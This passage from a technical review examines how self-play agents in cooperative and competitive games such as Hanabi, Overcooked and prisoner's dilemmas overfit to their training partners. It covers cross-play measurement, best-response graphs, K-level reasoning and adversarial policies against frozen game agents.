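| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

In these cross-play games, every player comes from a different training run, so even in a five-player team no two agents have trained together, and a single misunderstanding can lose the game for the whole team. A larger bonus for random play raised the two-player cross-play score to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at 24.48. The gap therefore depends heavily on how the agents were trained, and no single number should be quoted as the gap for Hanabi.

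### Overcooked with people

To learn how self-play agents would do with people, Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing in each of the five standard kitchens, keeping 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half to imitate the players. They used one model as a training partner for new agents and the other, which they called the proxy human, as a test partner.

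The experiment compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of three, or with the first human model. Each type of agent had five seeds and played 100 games of 400 steps with the proxy human. The self-play agents performed excellently when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the imitation model, which was trained only to copy people.

A lower score with the proxy doesn't prove that the agents had overfitted, because the proxy might play badly. The researchers therefore trained another agent directly with the proxy to see how well a team with the proxy could score. This pair scored less than a pair of self-play agents, so the proxy's weakness explained part of the drop. But the new agent also scored much higher with the proxy than the self-play agents had, and only this second gap counts as a failure to cooperate. Cross-play between seeds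 mostly avoids this problem, because the new partner is usually about as skilled as the old one.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of those two kinds in the rest. Across all five kitchens, agent type significantly affected the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agents' advantage over self-play agents was also significant (p = .01).

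This result is less secure than it looks. The researchers removed 41 games before the analysis, some because they were broken and others because the person was mainly getting in the agent's way to see what would happen. When they included these games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). They report that the overall effect was still significant at p < .01, but the statistic they give, F(2, 250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p of about .02. The agents in the user study were also older versions, trained with slightly different settings from the ones in the simulations.

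The effect was weaker with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. People couldn't always compensate, however. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while the person was filling the bottom one.

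Later work has changed the explanation more than the finding. Carroll and colleagues considered whether a human model helps merely because it behaves more randomly than a trained agent and so creates a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, since agents from the small population also did badly with people, and planning programs, which can handle any situation, did badly with the proxy. The stored-starts experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes this explanation much more plausible, because a wider range of starting positions closed most of the gap in Forced Coordination without any human data. But that experiment tested agents with other agents, so it doesn't show how much of the failure with people has the same cause.

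Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent on many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests a method that varies both the kitchens and the partners during training. In its user study, 73 people played 200-step games in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with agents from six methods, in random order, and the new method performed better than the earlier ones. Each person played with every method, so differences between people affected all the methods equally, which makes the design better than the one from 2019. But none of the six methods was ordinary self-play in one kitchen, so the study did not measure the original effect again.

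### How many independent measurements are there?

Training an agent takes hours or days, while testing a pair takes seconds, so researchers usually pair every run with every other. Ten runs give 90 entries off the diagonal. Each run contributes to 18 of these entries, so the standard error (roughly, how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the whole experiment) should not be calculated as though they were 90 independent measurements.

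The error can be large. Suppose one run in ten, on average, produces an agent that scores 0 with every stranger, while any two of the other agents score 20 together. Ten runs with no bad agent give an average cross-play of 20, ten runs with one give 16, and ten runs with two give 12.4. These outcomes have probabilities of about 35%, 39% and 19%, so repeating the experiment typically moves the average by three or four points. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.85 with one bad agent and zero with none.

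In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the twelve agents with the additional prediction task averaged 17.65 in cross-play, but the average rises to 21.09 without the worst agent. These averages imply that the worst agent scored only about half a point on average with the other eleven. A team that happened to train only those eleven would have reported a gap between self-play and cross-play of about 3 points instead of 6.4.

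Forkel and colleagues propose using each run in only one pairing. In the example, run 1 plays with run 2, run 3 with run 4, and so on, which gives five independent scores. With one bad agent, the average is still 16, but the standard error is now 4, which is about right. They point out that pairing every run with every other gives a correct average in the long run and only the standard error is wrong.

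The drawback is that m independent scores in an n-player game require m × n training runs. Forkel and colleagues did not follow their own advice in the Hanabi table above, because one run took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five. They instead used the conventional formula with four or five runs.

With so few runs, the problem can also go undetected. In the three-action game, suppose each run is equally likely to settle on action 1 or action 2. Three runs all choose the same action a quarter of the time, in which case cross-play is 2 and the gap is zero. Otherwise, one pair matches and two clash, for an average of −0.67. Three runs can therefore never produce the true average of 0. With eight runs, the chance that they all agree falls to 1 in 128.

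Cross-play scores in larger games also tend to cluster around a few separate values. For this reason, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained eight seeds of each version of their code in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. In one version, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. The conventional scheme, in which every agent plays every other, makes the result look much more certain than it is. Wolski and colleagues argue that it would also include the weak agents in a disproportionate number of pairings, but this isn't quite right, because on average they affect about 64% of pairings under either scheme.

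### Changing the code as well as the seed

Even agents trained from a hundred different seeds share the same code, and a detail such as its tie-breaking rule can push them all towards a convention that another team's agents don't share. Zero-shot coordination is supposed to cover the case where separate teams agree on a training method, each writes its own program, and the resulting agents have to work together. Testing that properly would mean paying several teams to implement the same method.

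Wolski and colleagues simulated it by changing the details of one program. They trained agents to play the Yokai game using independent PPO with Other-Play, a modification of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions. The changes included the network type, number of layers, weight initialization and learning-rate schedule. This gave 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds, for a total of 176 policies.

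They discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, because two incompetent agents score low together whether or not their conventions match. For the other 11, they compared cross-play between seeds of the same implementation with cross-play between different implementations.

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
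| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 points is well within the uncertainty, so changing the code had no detectable effect beyond that of changing the seed. This is good evidence that changing only the seed was an adequate test here. However, given the uncertainty, the true difference could still be perhaps 0.3 points. The implementations also came from one team making deliberate changes to one program, and independent teams might interpret an ambiguous description in ways that team did not consider.

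Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination. Those limits matter because results from Hanabi suggest the opposite of what they found. When Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different bonuses for random play were compatible only if the bonuses were large and similar. Two teams could easily choose bonuses further apart.

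Ordinary self-play may be even more sensitive, since it does nothing to discourage arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Their own SAD agents, which also differed in network design, had averaged 2.52 in cross-play. The published agent had been picked for its good cross-play, which biases the comparison, but that alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 18 points.

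### Partners from a different algorithm

A harder test pairs agents that trained with different algorithms. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives the formula. If a run of algorithm 𝒜 produces the pair (A₁, A₂) and a run of algorithm ℬ produces the pair (B₁, B₂), the score is the average, over many such runs, of

½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Ordinary cross-play is the special case in which 𝒜 and ℬ are the same. When they differ, the agents no longer share the habits that come from a common algorithm, and the result depends as much on ℬ as on 𝒜.

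In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues noticed that runs of Rainbow, another learning agent, tended to converge on similar strategies. They suggested two reasons: Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it few possible strategies, and almost all its early games score 0, so every run begins learning from practically the same estimates. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five Rainbow agents from different seeds and measured every pairing.

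| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 17.79 | 19.01 | 18.30 | 19.11 | 18.93 |
| **2** | 19.01 | 18.95 | 18.31 | 19.22 | 18.49 |
| **3** | 18.30 | 18.31 | 18.13 | 19.33 | 18.74 |
| **4** | 19.11 | 19.22 | 19.33 | 19.19 | 18.53 |
| **5** | 18.93 | 18.49 | 18.74 | 18.53 | 18.70 |

These agents average 18.55 in self-play and 18.80 in cross-play, so the gap is slightly negative and, by the usual measure, they have not overfitted. Yet they did very badly with simple programs that follow hand-written rules, such as "play a card that is certain to be safe". Those programs are not especially difficult partners, since two of the better ones, Piers and VDB, scored 17.23 together, slightly more than either scored with its own copy.

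Hu and colleagues treat cross-play between seeds as an easy-to-run proxy for play with people, because agents that fail with partners from other seeds are unlikely to succeed with humans. This reasoning supports rejecting methods that score poorly. The Rainbow agents show why a good score isn't enough to conclude that a method works with people, and two other sets of Hanabi results show how much scores can drop when the type of partner changes.

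| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | People or imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-play agent, two players | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| Other-Play agents, three players | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |

The first row comes from Hu and colleagues, who had 20 members of a board game club play with the agent. The human score is generous because it includes cards played before a third failed play, which ended 85% of the games. If those games had counted as 0, the average would have been at most 3.75. The second row comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), where the human-like partner is a bot trained to copy human play.

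Training with the intended partners doesn't make an agent generally cooperative either. When Canaan and colleagues trained Rainbow with the rule-based programs, it scored reasonably with those programs but played badly with a copy of itself.

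## What does a self-edge in a best-response graph show?

A cross-play matrix for fifty agents has 2,500 entries, so researchers often make it easier to read by reducing it to a graph with a node for each agent and arrows between them. Papers on self-play use two kinds of graph, and an arrow from an agent to itself means something different in each.

In a training graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is trained to do well with or against Y, so self-play is an arrow from an agent to itself. A best-response graph instead shows how agents perform after training. It has an arrow from X to Y when X scores at least as well with or against Y as any other agent in the set. In a cross-play matrix, the highest score in each column gives an arrow from that row's agent to that column's agent, and tied scores each give one. An agent therefore has a self-edge when its score on the diagonal is the highest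 in its column or ties for highest.

Both definitions draw the arrow from the responder to the agent it responds to, but papers differ on the direction and the names. Garnelo and colleagues call the training graph an interaction graph and use both directions. In their list of graphs, an agent that learns to beat everyone has arrows pointing to its opponents, but their sampling procedure picks an agent's opponents from those whose arrows point to it. *Evaluation and Learning in Two-Player Symmetric Games via Best and Better Responses* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) instead draw each arrow from a strategy to its best response. Reversing the arrows doesn't affect self-edges, but it changes what the other arrows mean. An agent with many arrows pointing to it is a good response to many others in Yan's graph, while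 here many others respond to it equally well.

### The three-action game as a graph

Suppose that in the three-action game, agent A always plays action 1, B always plays action 2 and C always plays action 3. A is the only best response to itself, so it has a self-edge, and the same is true of B. Every agent scores 1 with C, so all three, including C itself, have arrows to C.

| Agent | Self-edge | Score with a copy | Average with the other two |
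|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | 2 | −0.5 |
| **B** | Yes | 2 | −0.5 |
| **C** | Yes, in a tie | 1 | 1 |

A self-edge shows that an agent paired with itself is an equilibrium within the set. If both players use A, neither would gain by switching to B or C. A self-edge points to overfitting only if the agent also scores poorly with unfamiliar agents, and the graph doesn't contain those scores. All three agents have self-edges, but only A and B score poorly with unfamiliar agents.

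The graph also omits how much better one response is than another. Suppose a mismatch between actions 1 and 2 scored 1.9 instead of −2. The graph would keep the same five arrows, but A would average 1.45 with B and C, above C's average of 1. If a mismatch scored −100, the arrows would still be the same, but A would average −49.5. The payoff matrix is therefore needed to tell whether a mismatch is harmless or disastrous.

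Ranking agents by the graph alone can put them in the wrong order. Yan and colleagues consider contests in which each player must commit to a strategy without knowing the opponent's. Their ranking uses a walk that starts at any strategy and repeatedly moves to a best response to the current one. Strategies in a group that the walk can enter but never leave rank above all the others. In the three-action game, the walk can go from C to A or B, where it stays. A and B therefore rank above C, although C does better with the other agents. Their examples, such as Go and poker, are competitive, but their definition covers any symmetric two-player game, including this one.

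Not having a self-edge isn't a sign of flexibility either. None of the five Rainbow agents in Canaan and colleagues' Hanabi matrix has a self-edge. Agents 1, 2 and 3 do best with agent 4, agent 4 does best with agent 3, and agent 5 does best with agent 1. Yet these agents did very badly with rule-based programs, which are not in the matrix. In Schmid's crossroads example, a driver who always goes and a driver who always stops are best responses to each other. The graph therefore has an arrow in each direction and no self-edges, but two drivers who always go still crash.

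### Good and bad self-edges

An agent that is the best response to itself can play well or badly. Martucci and colleagues study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player remembers only the last round. A player can face four situations and has two actions in each, which gives 16 strategies. Three of them are best responses to themselves. The first always defects. The second, Grim Trigger, cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. The third, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Two copies of Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation, which gives both players a higher payoff than the mutual defection that always results from two copies of the first strategy.

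The graph also doesn't show how often training ends at each self-edge. To study this, Martucci and colleagues used a simpler version in which players remember only whether they both cooperated. Over a range of settings, always defecting and Grim Trigger both remain equilibria. They then varied how far each player moves towards its newly learned best response at each update. Smaller steps made cooperation more likely at some settings and defection more likely at others, although the graph and its self-edges stayed the same.

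An agent that does well with almost everyone can also have a self-edge. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) compared eleven algorithms for repeated two-player games. In this case, each node in the graph is an algorithm that keeps learning during play, rather than a fixed policy. Every algorithm played every other and a copy of itself in 600 games of 13 types, for 100,000 rounds per game. The researchers scored the last 10,000 rounds on a scale from 0 to 1.

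When two of these averages are close, chance can decide which algorithm comes out ahead. Zawadzki and colleagues therefore recalculated each average about 2,500 times from random samples of the results, a technique called bootstrapping. If an algorithm's 95% interval overlapped that of the apparent best response, they counted both as best responses.

By this standard, Q-learning was the only one of the eleven algorithms with a self-edge. Q-learning is a simple method that estimates the value of each action without modeling the opponent. It also had the highest average reward over all opponents, at 0.714, though its lead over the second-best algorithm, at 0.710, was not significant. Choosing actions at random averaged 0.480. Q-learning was a best response to eight of the eleven algorithms, so its self-edge is a sign of general strength, not overfitting.

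The bootstrapping also shows how certain the self-edge is. Two copies of Q-learning were in equilibrium in 90.2% of the bootstrap samples. In the rest, the equilibrium paired Q-learning with Determined, an algorithm that picks its favourite equilibrium and plays its part in it forever. Determined had no self-edge over all the games together, partly because two copies can keep playing their parts in different equilibria. But two copies of Determined were in equilibrium in seven of the 13 types of game taken separately, so self-edges depend on the games in the test as well as the agents.

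### Self-edges in zero-sum games

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent scores zero on average against a copy of itself, so it has a self-edge exactly when no agent in the set beats it. Suppose the set has three agents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each is the best response to one of the others, so the arrows form a ring and there are no self-edges. If a fourth agent is added that plays each action with probability 1/3, every agent scores zero against it. All four agents, including the new one, then have arrows to it, which gives it the only self-edge.

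In a small set, a self-edge means only that no other member can beat the agent. For example, if the set contains just rock and scissors, rock has a self-edge, although paper would beat it every time. If the set included every possible policy, a self-edge would mean that the agent's exploitability is zero.

How much a self-edge shows in a competitive game therefore depends on which other agents are in the set. Garnelo and colleagues tested a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some rocks are stronger than others. They rated 90 populations of agents against two sets of opponents, one with more varied strategies than the other. Because the game is simple, they could also rate the populations against all of its equilibrium strategies. Ratings from the more varied set were closer to these true ratings, and this advantage was larger in a harder version of the game.

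Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so in a symmetric game of this kind, any two agents with self-edges are also best responses to each other, and arrows join them in both directions. But in a cooperative game, two agents can have self-edges with no arrow between them, as A and B do in the three-action game, and this can be a sign of incompatible conventions.

### Replacing the self-edge with a ladder

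If training with a copy creates private conventions, removing the self-edge from the training graph might help. K-level reasoning, an idea from the study of how people play games, does this by arranging agents in a ladder. The bachelor's thesis *Training human-AI agent in Overcooked* (Vos, 2022) explains the idea with a contest in which each person tries to guess half of the average guess. If you expect the others to choose at random from 0 to 100, your best guess is 25. If you expect everyone else to reason that way, your best guess is about 13, and so on towards zero.

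Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) applied this to two-player Hanabi in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Level 0 chooses uniformly among the legal moves, and each level from 1 to 5 learns a best response to the level below. The training graph has an arrow from each of these levels to the one below and no self-edges.

The hierarchy starts with a random player to prevent conventions. Its hints are true, but it chooses them at random, so the choice carries no information about which card to play. Level 1 can therefore learn only from what a hint literally reveals. In principle, each level determines the next, so two teams that both start from the random player should end up with compatible agents.

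How the levels are trained matters a lot in practice. Hu and colleagues had already tried the ladder in Hanabi without success. Like them, Cui and colleagues first trained the levels sequentially, giving each level 24 hours and then freezing it while the next one learned. They also tried a synchronous version that trains all the levels at once for 24 hours, with each level regularly receiving an updated copy of the one below. Each level trains for the same time in both versions, so longer training doesn't explain the difference between them.

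The researchers trained five ladders of each kind from different seeds, then paired each agent with the level below from its own ladder and from the others.

| Level | Sequential: own ladder | Sequential: other ladders | Synchronous: own ladder | Synchronous: other ladders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
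| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

The sequential agents still overfit, but to the level below instead of to a copy. From level 3 upwards, they score more than five points lower when the level below comes from another ladder. The usual self-play/cross-play gap does not show this, because the agents trained with neither kind of partner it compares. Sequential level 5 agents average 16.97 with their own copies and 17.17 with level 5 agents from other ladders. Finding overfitting requires comparing an agent's score with its actual training partner to its score with the same kind of partner from another run.

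Many of the lost points came from games that ended with three failed plays. This happened in 0.4% of games when a sequential level 5 agent played with the level 4 agent from its own ladder, and in 19.8% when it played with a level 4 agent from another ladder. The second figure is very uncertain, with a reported error of 18 percentage points. In more than 90% of these failures, the agent rated playing a card as good and the safe alternatives, hinting and discarding, as bad. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agent was in situations unlike those it had trained in. In the synchronous version, the rate of such games rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

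Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to how policies change during training. Each level starts by playing almost at random and becomes more predictable as it learns. An agent training on the level above therefore meets many versions of its partner, and their average behaviour is more random than that of any one version. For example, if a partner always hints colour early on and always hints rank later, its average behaviour is a mixture of the two. The learner sees more situations and can rely less on any particular move having a hidden meaning.

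Part of this explanation was tested by training a model to infer hidden information from the play of level 1. The model's prediction error was 1.70 when it learned from ten versions saved during training, and 1.58 when it learned from only the final version. The moves of a changing partner therefore carry less information, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, the test covered only the first level and doesn't separate the effect of less informative moves from that of seeing more situations.

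### Scores with unfamiliar bots

Cui and colleagues also tested two other training graphs. In one, called a cognitive hierarchy, each level trains with a mixture of all the levels below it. The other keeps the synchronous ladder and adds a final agent. This agent trains alongside the ladder as a best response to all its levels, with more weight on the top two.

They then paired the agents with three bots. Rank Bot usually gives hints about rank, and Color Bot about colour. Clone Bot imitates human moves from 208,974 online games.

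| Training graph | Own copy | Other runs | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential ladder | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous ladder | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, synchronous | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Synchronous ladder with final best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

The final best response did best with every kind of partner. It scored 23.40 with a copy of itself although it never trained with one, so an agent doesn't need a self-edge to play well with its copy. The cognitive hierarchy also trained with several levels but did worse than the plain synchronous ladder. Cui and colleagues think this is because most of its partners came from the lower levels, whose unreliable responses made it less likely to give hints.

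Changing the graph didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar partners. The best agents lost about six points or more with each of the three bots, compared with less than a quarter of a point with agents from other runs. They still played much better with Clone Bot than an agent trained with Other-Play, which scored 8.55. That is good evidence that a ladder can reduce dependence on private conventions, but the agents still have trouble with the conventions of other kinds of players.

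The ladder also works only if the first level can learn something from its random partner. Vos used two Overcooked kitchens to test a version of the ladder that adds a final best response. In Cramped Room, where one cook can make soup alone, the resulting agent averaged 107 with four other kinds of agents, compared with 109 for an agent trained by self-play and 112 for one trained in a population. In Forced Coordination, where each soup needs both cooks, the random partner and the first level delivered about one soup in 2,000 games. The first level therefore had almost no success to learn from, and the levels above it failed too.

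Vos's experiment isn't a fair test of which method is best, because it was small, didn't tune the ladder's training settings, and trained each level with a mixture of all the lower levels instead of just the one below. But the failure in Forced Coordination has a clear cause that would probably affect other versions of the ladder. A cook in that kitchen can't deliver anything without the other cook, whereas a Hanabi player can play at least some cards correctly without sensible help.

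### Nine training graphs in competitive games

Garnelo and colleagues compared a wider range of training graphs, this time in competitive games. They trained populations of four agents and changed only which opponents each agent learned from.

| Graph | Each agent trains against |
|---|---|
| All-to-all | Every agent, including itself |
| Self-play | Past versions of itself |
| Cycle | One neighbour in a ring |
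| Hierarchical cycle | One neighbour in a ring, except for one agent outside the ring that trains against everyone in it |
| PSRO | Every agent with a lower number |
| Play better | The agents that beat it |
| Play worse | The agents it beats |
| Play worse and self | The agents it beats, and itself |
| Rectified Nash | The agents it beats, if it belongs to the population's equilibrium mixture; otherwise itself |

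The first five graphs stay fixed. The other four change during training as agents start to win or lose against each other.

In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, the self-play agents had self-edges in the training graph, but they cycled through strategies throughout training and never settled on one that was a best response to itself. With the all-to-all graph, the agents tended to move together towards the same strategy because they all had the same objective. Graphs with a ring let the agents specialise, since each could focus on beating one agent that wasn't focused on beating it. Populations with more varied useful strategies generally performed better, both in this game and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide 100 tokens between seven areas and try to win the most areas.

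These results depend on how well the graph suits the game. A ring resembles the structure of rock-paper-scissors, so it's not surprising that it works there. The results for each graph also come from the ten populations with the most varied strategies out of 15 trained, so they look somewhat better than a typical population's would.

In StarCraft II, a much more complicated war game, the order was different. Garnelo and colleagues tested five of the graphs by measuring how often the best agent in each population beat a set of scripted opponents. That agent won 47% of games with the all-to-all graph, 46% with the hierarchical cycle, 44% with self-play, 43% with rectified Nash and 30% with the simple cycle. Replacing self-edges with a simple cycle lowered the win rate by 14 points, while adding edges to every other agent raised it by three. The published figures have no error bars, so the three-point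 gain may not be real.

Each of the five populations never beat at least one scripted opponent, so scoring them by their worst result instead of their average would have given all five a zero. Changing the training graph affected how many opponents the agents could handle but did not remove their weaknesses.

### Leaving self-edges out of the measurement

In a cooperative game, one could also ignore how well agents play with their copies and ask which other agents they work with best. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a preference graph, in which each agent has an arrow to the other agent with which it scores highest. When both players receive the same score, this resembles the best-response graph with its arrows reversed, except that an agent that would score highest with its copy points to the best of the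 others instead.

If an agent has d arrows pointing to it in a graph of n agents, its preference centrality is

1 − d/(n − 1).

An agent's preference centrality is 0 if it is every other agent's best partner and 1 if it is nobody's. In the three-action game, A and B both score higher with C than with each other, so C's preference centrality is 0. C scores the same with A as with B, so A and B each have a preference centrality of 0.5 when ties are counted. The preference graph correctly shows that C is the best partner for strangers, which the self-edges did not show.

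Li and colleagues use this measure to find a problem that can be missed by looking only at average scores. They examined an Overcooked method that trains a varied population of agents, then trains a learner to play with them. The average reward rose throughout training, but after a while many of the saved agents scored higher with earlier versions of the learner than with new ones. They call this cooperative incompatibility.

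Like the best-response graph, the preference graph has the weakness of ignoring margins. Suppose P and Q score 50 together, R scores 45 with P and 20 with Q, and a new agent scores 44 with all three. The new agent is no agent's best partner, so its preference centrality is 1, the worst possible value. But its score with each agent is within six points of that agent's best, and it works far better with R than Q does. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts any value above 0 for a new agent as incompatibility, which is a very strict standard.

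### Should training keep some self-play?

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called COLE, adds agents to a population one at a time. It measures how well the existing agents play together and trains the new agent mostly with those that cooperate badly. The new agent can also train with a copy of itself. If w(s, p) is the score of agent s with partner p, and φ is the distribution of difficult partners, the training objective is

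average of w(s, p) over partners p drawn from φ + α · w(s, s),

where α controls the weight on self-play.

This lets researchers test the effect of the self-edge without changing the rest of the method. Li and colleagues compared a version with no self-play to one that got a quarter of its training data from self-play. They paired both with strong agents from four other methods, including ordinary self-play.

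| Kitchen | No self-play | One quarter self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 170 | 213 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 183 | 179 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 46 | 86 |
| Counter Circuit | 91 | 106 |

Some self-play helped in four of the five kitchens, probably because an agent learns to work with other competent partners better by practicing with a competent copy of itself than with partners chosen because they cooperate badly. Removing self-play also greatly reduced the agents' scores when they were paired with their own copies.

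The results with a model that imitates people were less one-sided. The version with some self-play did better in three kitchens, but the version without it did better in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Raising self-play to half or three quarters of the data generally gave worse results than either. Li and colleagues used the best model from each method for the strong partners, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with new training runs. Still, the experiment makes it hard to blame the self-edge itself, and the harm seems to come from having too little else in the training graph.

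In a later study of 130 people by Li and colleagues, participants preferred COLE to other methods on several measures, such as how well they felt the agent worked with them. The study compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the self-play contributed.

Self-play can matter even more in mixed-motive games. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against an opponent that learns to respond as well as possible to whatever the agent does. The agent learns a policy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response. The researchers add a self-play term to encourage the agent to cooperate with a copy of itself too, and they also test what happens without it.

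Aghajohari and colleagues first used a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. With the self-play term, the agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Without it, they learned to defect first and then copy, a strategy the researchers call cynic-tit-for-tat.

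| | Against tit-for-tat | Against cynic-tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | −6 | −9 |
| **Cynic-tit-for-tat** | −9 | −12 |

Two cynical agents both defect in the first round and then copy each other's defections until the end, so each loses 12 points. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout, and each loses 6. When the two kinds meet, they take turns defecting and each loses 9. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better response to both agents here, so in their best-response graph it has a self-edge and an arrow to the cynical agent. The cynical agent has no arrows to either.

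Removing self-play had a similar effect in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and can take the other player's coins or leave them alone. With self-play, two copies of the agent averaged 0.33 each, almost as much as the 0.34 that two players get by always cooperating. Without self-play, the agents did not cooperate with their copies and took advantage of an opponent that always cooperated. They had learned to demand as much as they could while still giving a return-maximizing opponent a reason to cooperate. This strategy works only against an opponent that gives in, so it fails against a copy, which does not give in.

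A self-edge in a training graph can stand for either of two procedures, and in the prisoner's dilemma one leads to cooperation and the other to defection. The self-play term in Best Response Shaping changes both copies of an agent together to improve the score they share. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric game, this is equivalent to training both players to increase the sum of their rewards. They also prove that the term has no effect in a symmetric zero-sum game, where that sum is always zero. Ordinary competitive self-play instead improves one player while treating its copy as a fixed opponent. When two agents learn the prisoner's dilemma by each increasing its own reward, they typically end up always defecting.

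## Do agents trained for competitive games have the same weakness?

A low score with agents from other runs is itself evidence of overfitting in a cooperative game, but in a competitive game an agent may lose to an agent from another run simply because that agent is better. An agent may also beat almost every opponent and still have a weakness that one opponent could exploit in every game. Researchers therefore test competitive agents by looking for the opponent that does best against them.

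### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) in a two-player zero-sum game as

½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where J is the first player's average return, the maximum is over every policy π₁′ the first player could use, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ the second player could use. For two players who always play rock, this is ½ · [1 − (−1)], or 1.

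A program can calculate this exactly in a small game, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In large games, researchers freeze the agent so that it stops learning, then train a new opponent against it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that freezing the agent turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. If T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of the next state when the opponent plays a and the agent plays b in state s, the new opponent faces

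T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the agent's frozen policy.

The agent is now a fixed part of the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train the attacker. The attacker needs to play many games against the agent but doesn't need access to the agent's network weights.

The attacker's score is a lower bound on exploitability, because no attacker can gain more than a best response would. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that has learned to play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20% gains an average of 0.6 against an agent that always plays rock, although the true exploitability is 1. With the same scoring, an attacker that plays both seats equally often and wins 97% of games shows that exploitability is at least 0.94. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker trained badly or too briefly.

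Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for settings in which an agent plays badly. This is faster, but it doesn't produce an opponent that can bring those settings about.

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained to control simulated robots. Those agents had learned by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

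In one of the games, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games. The attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues stopped the runner from seeing where the blocker was.

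| | Ordinary blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees the blocker** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner cannot see the blocker** | 78% | at most 1% |

The attacker therefore wins by changing what the runner sees rather than by blocking its path. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to beat the runner. The attacker had found particular poses that the runner responded to badly.

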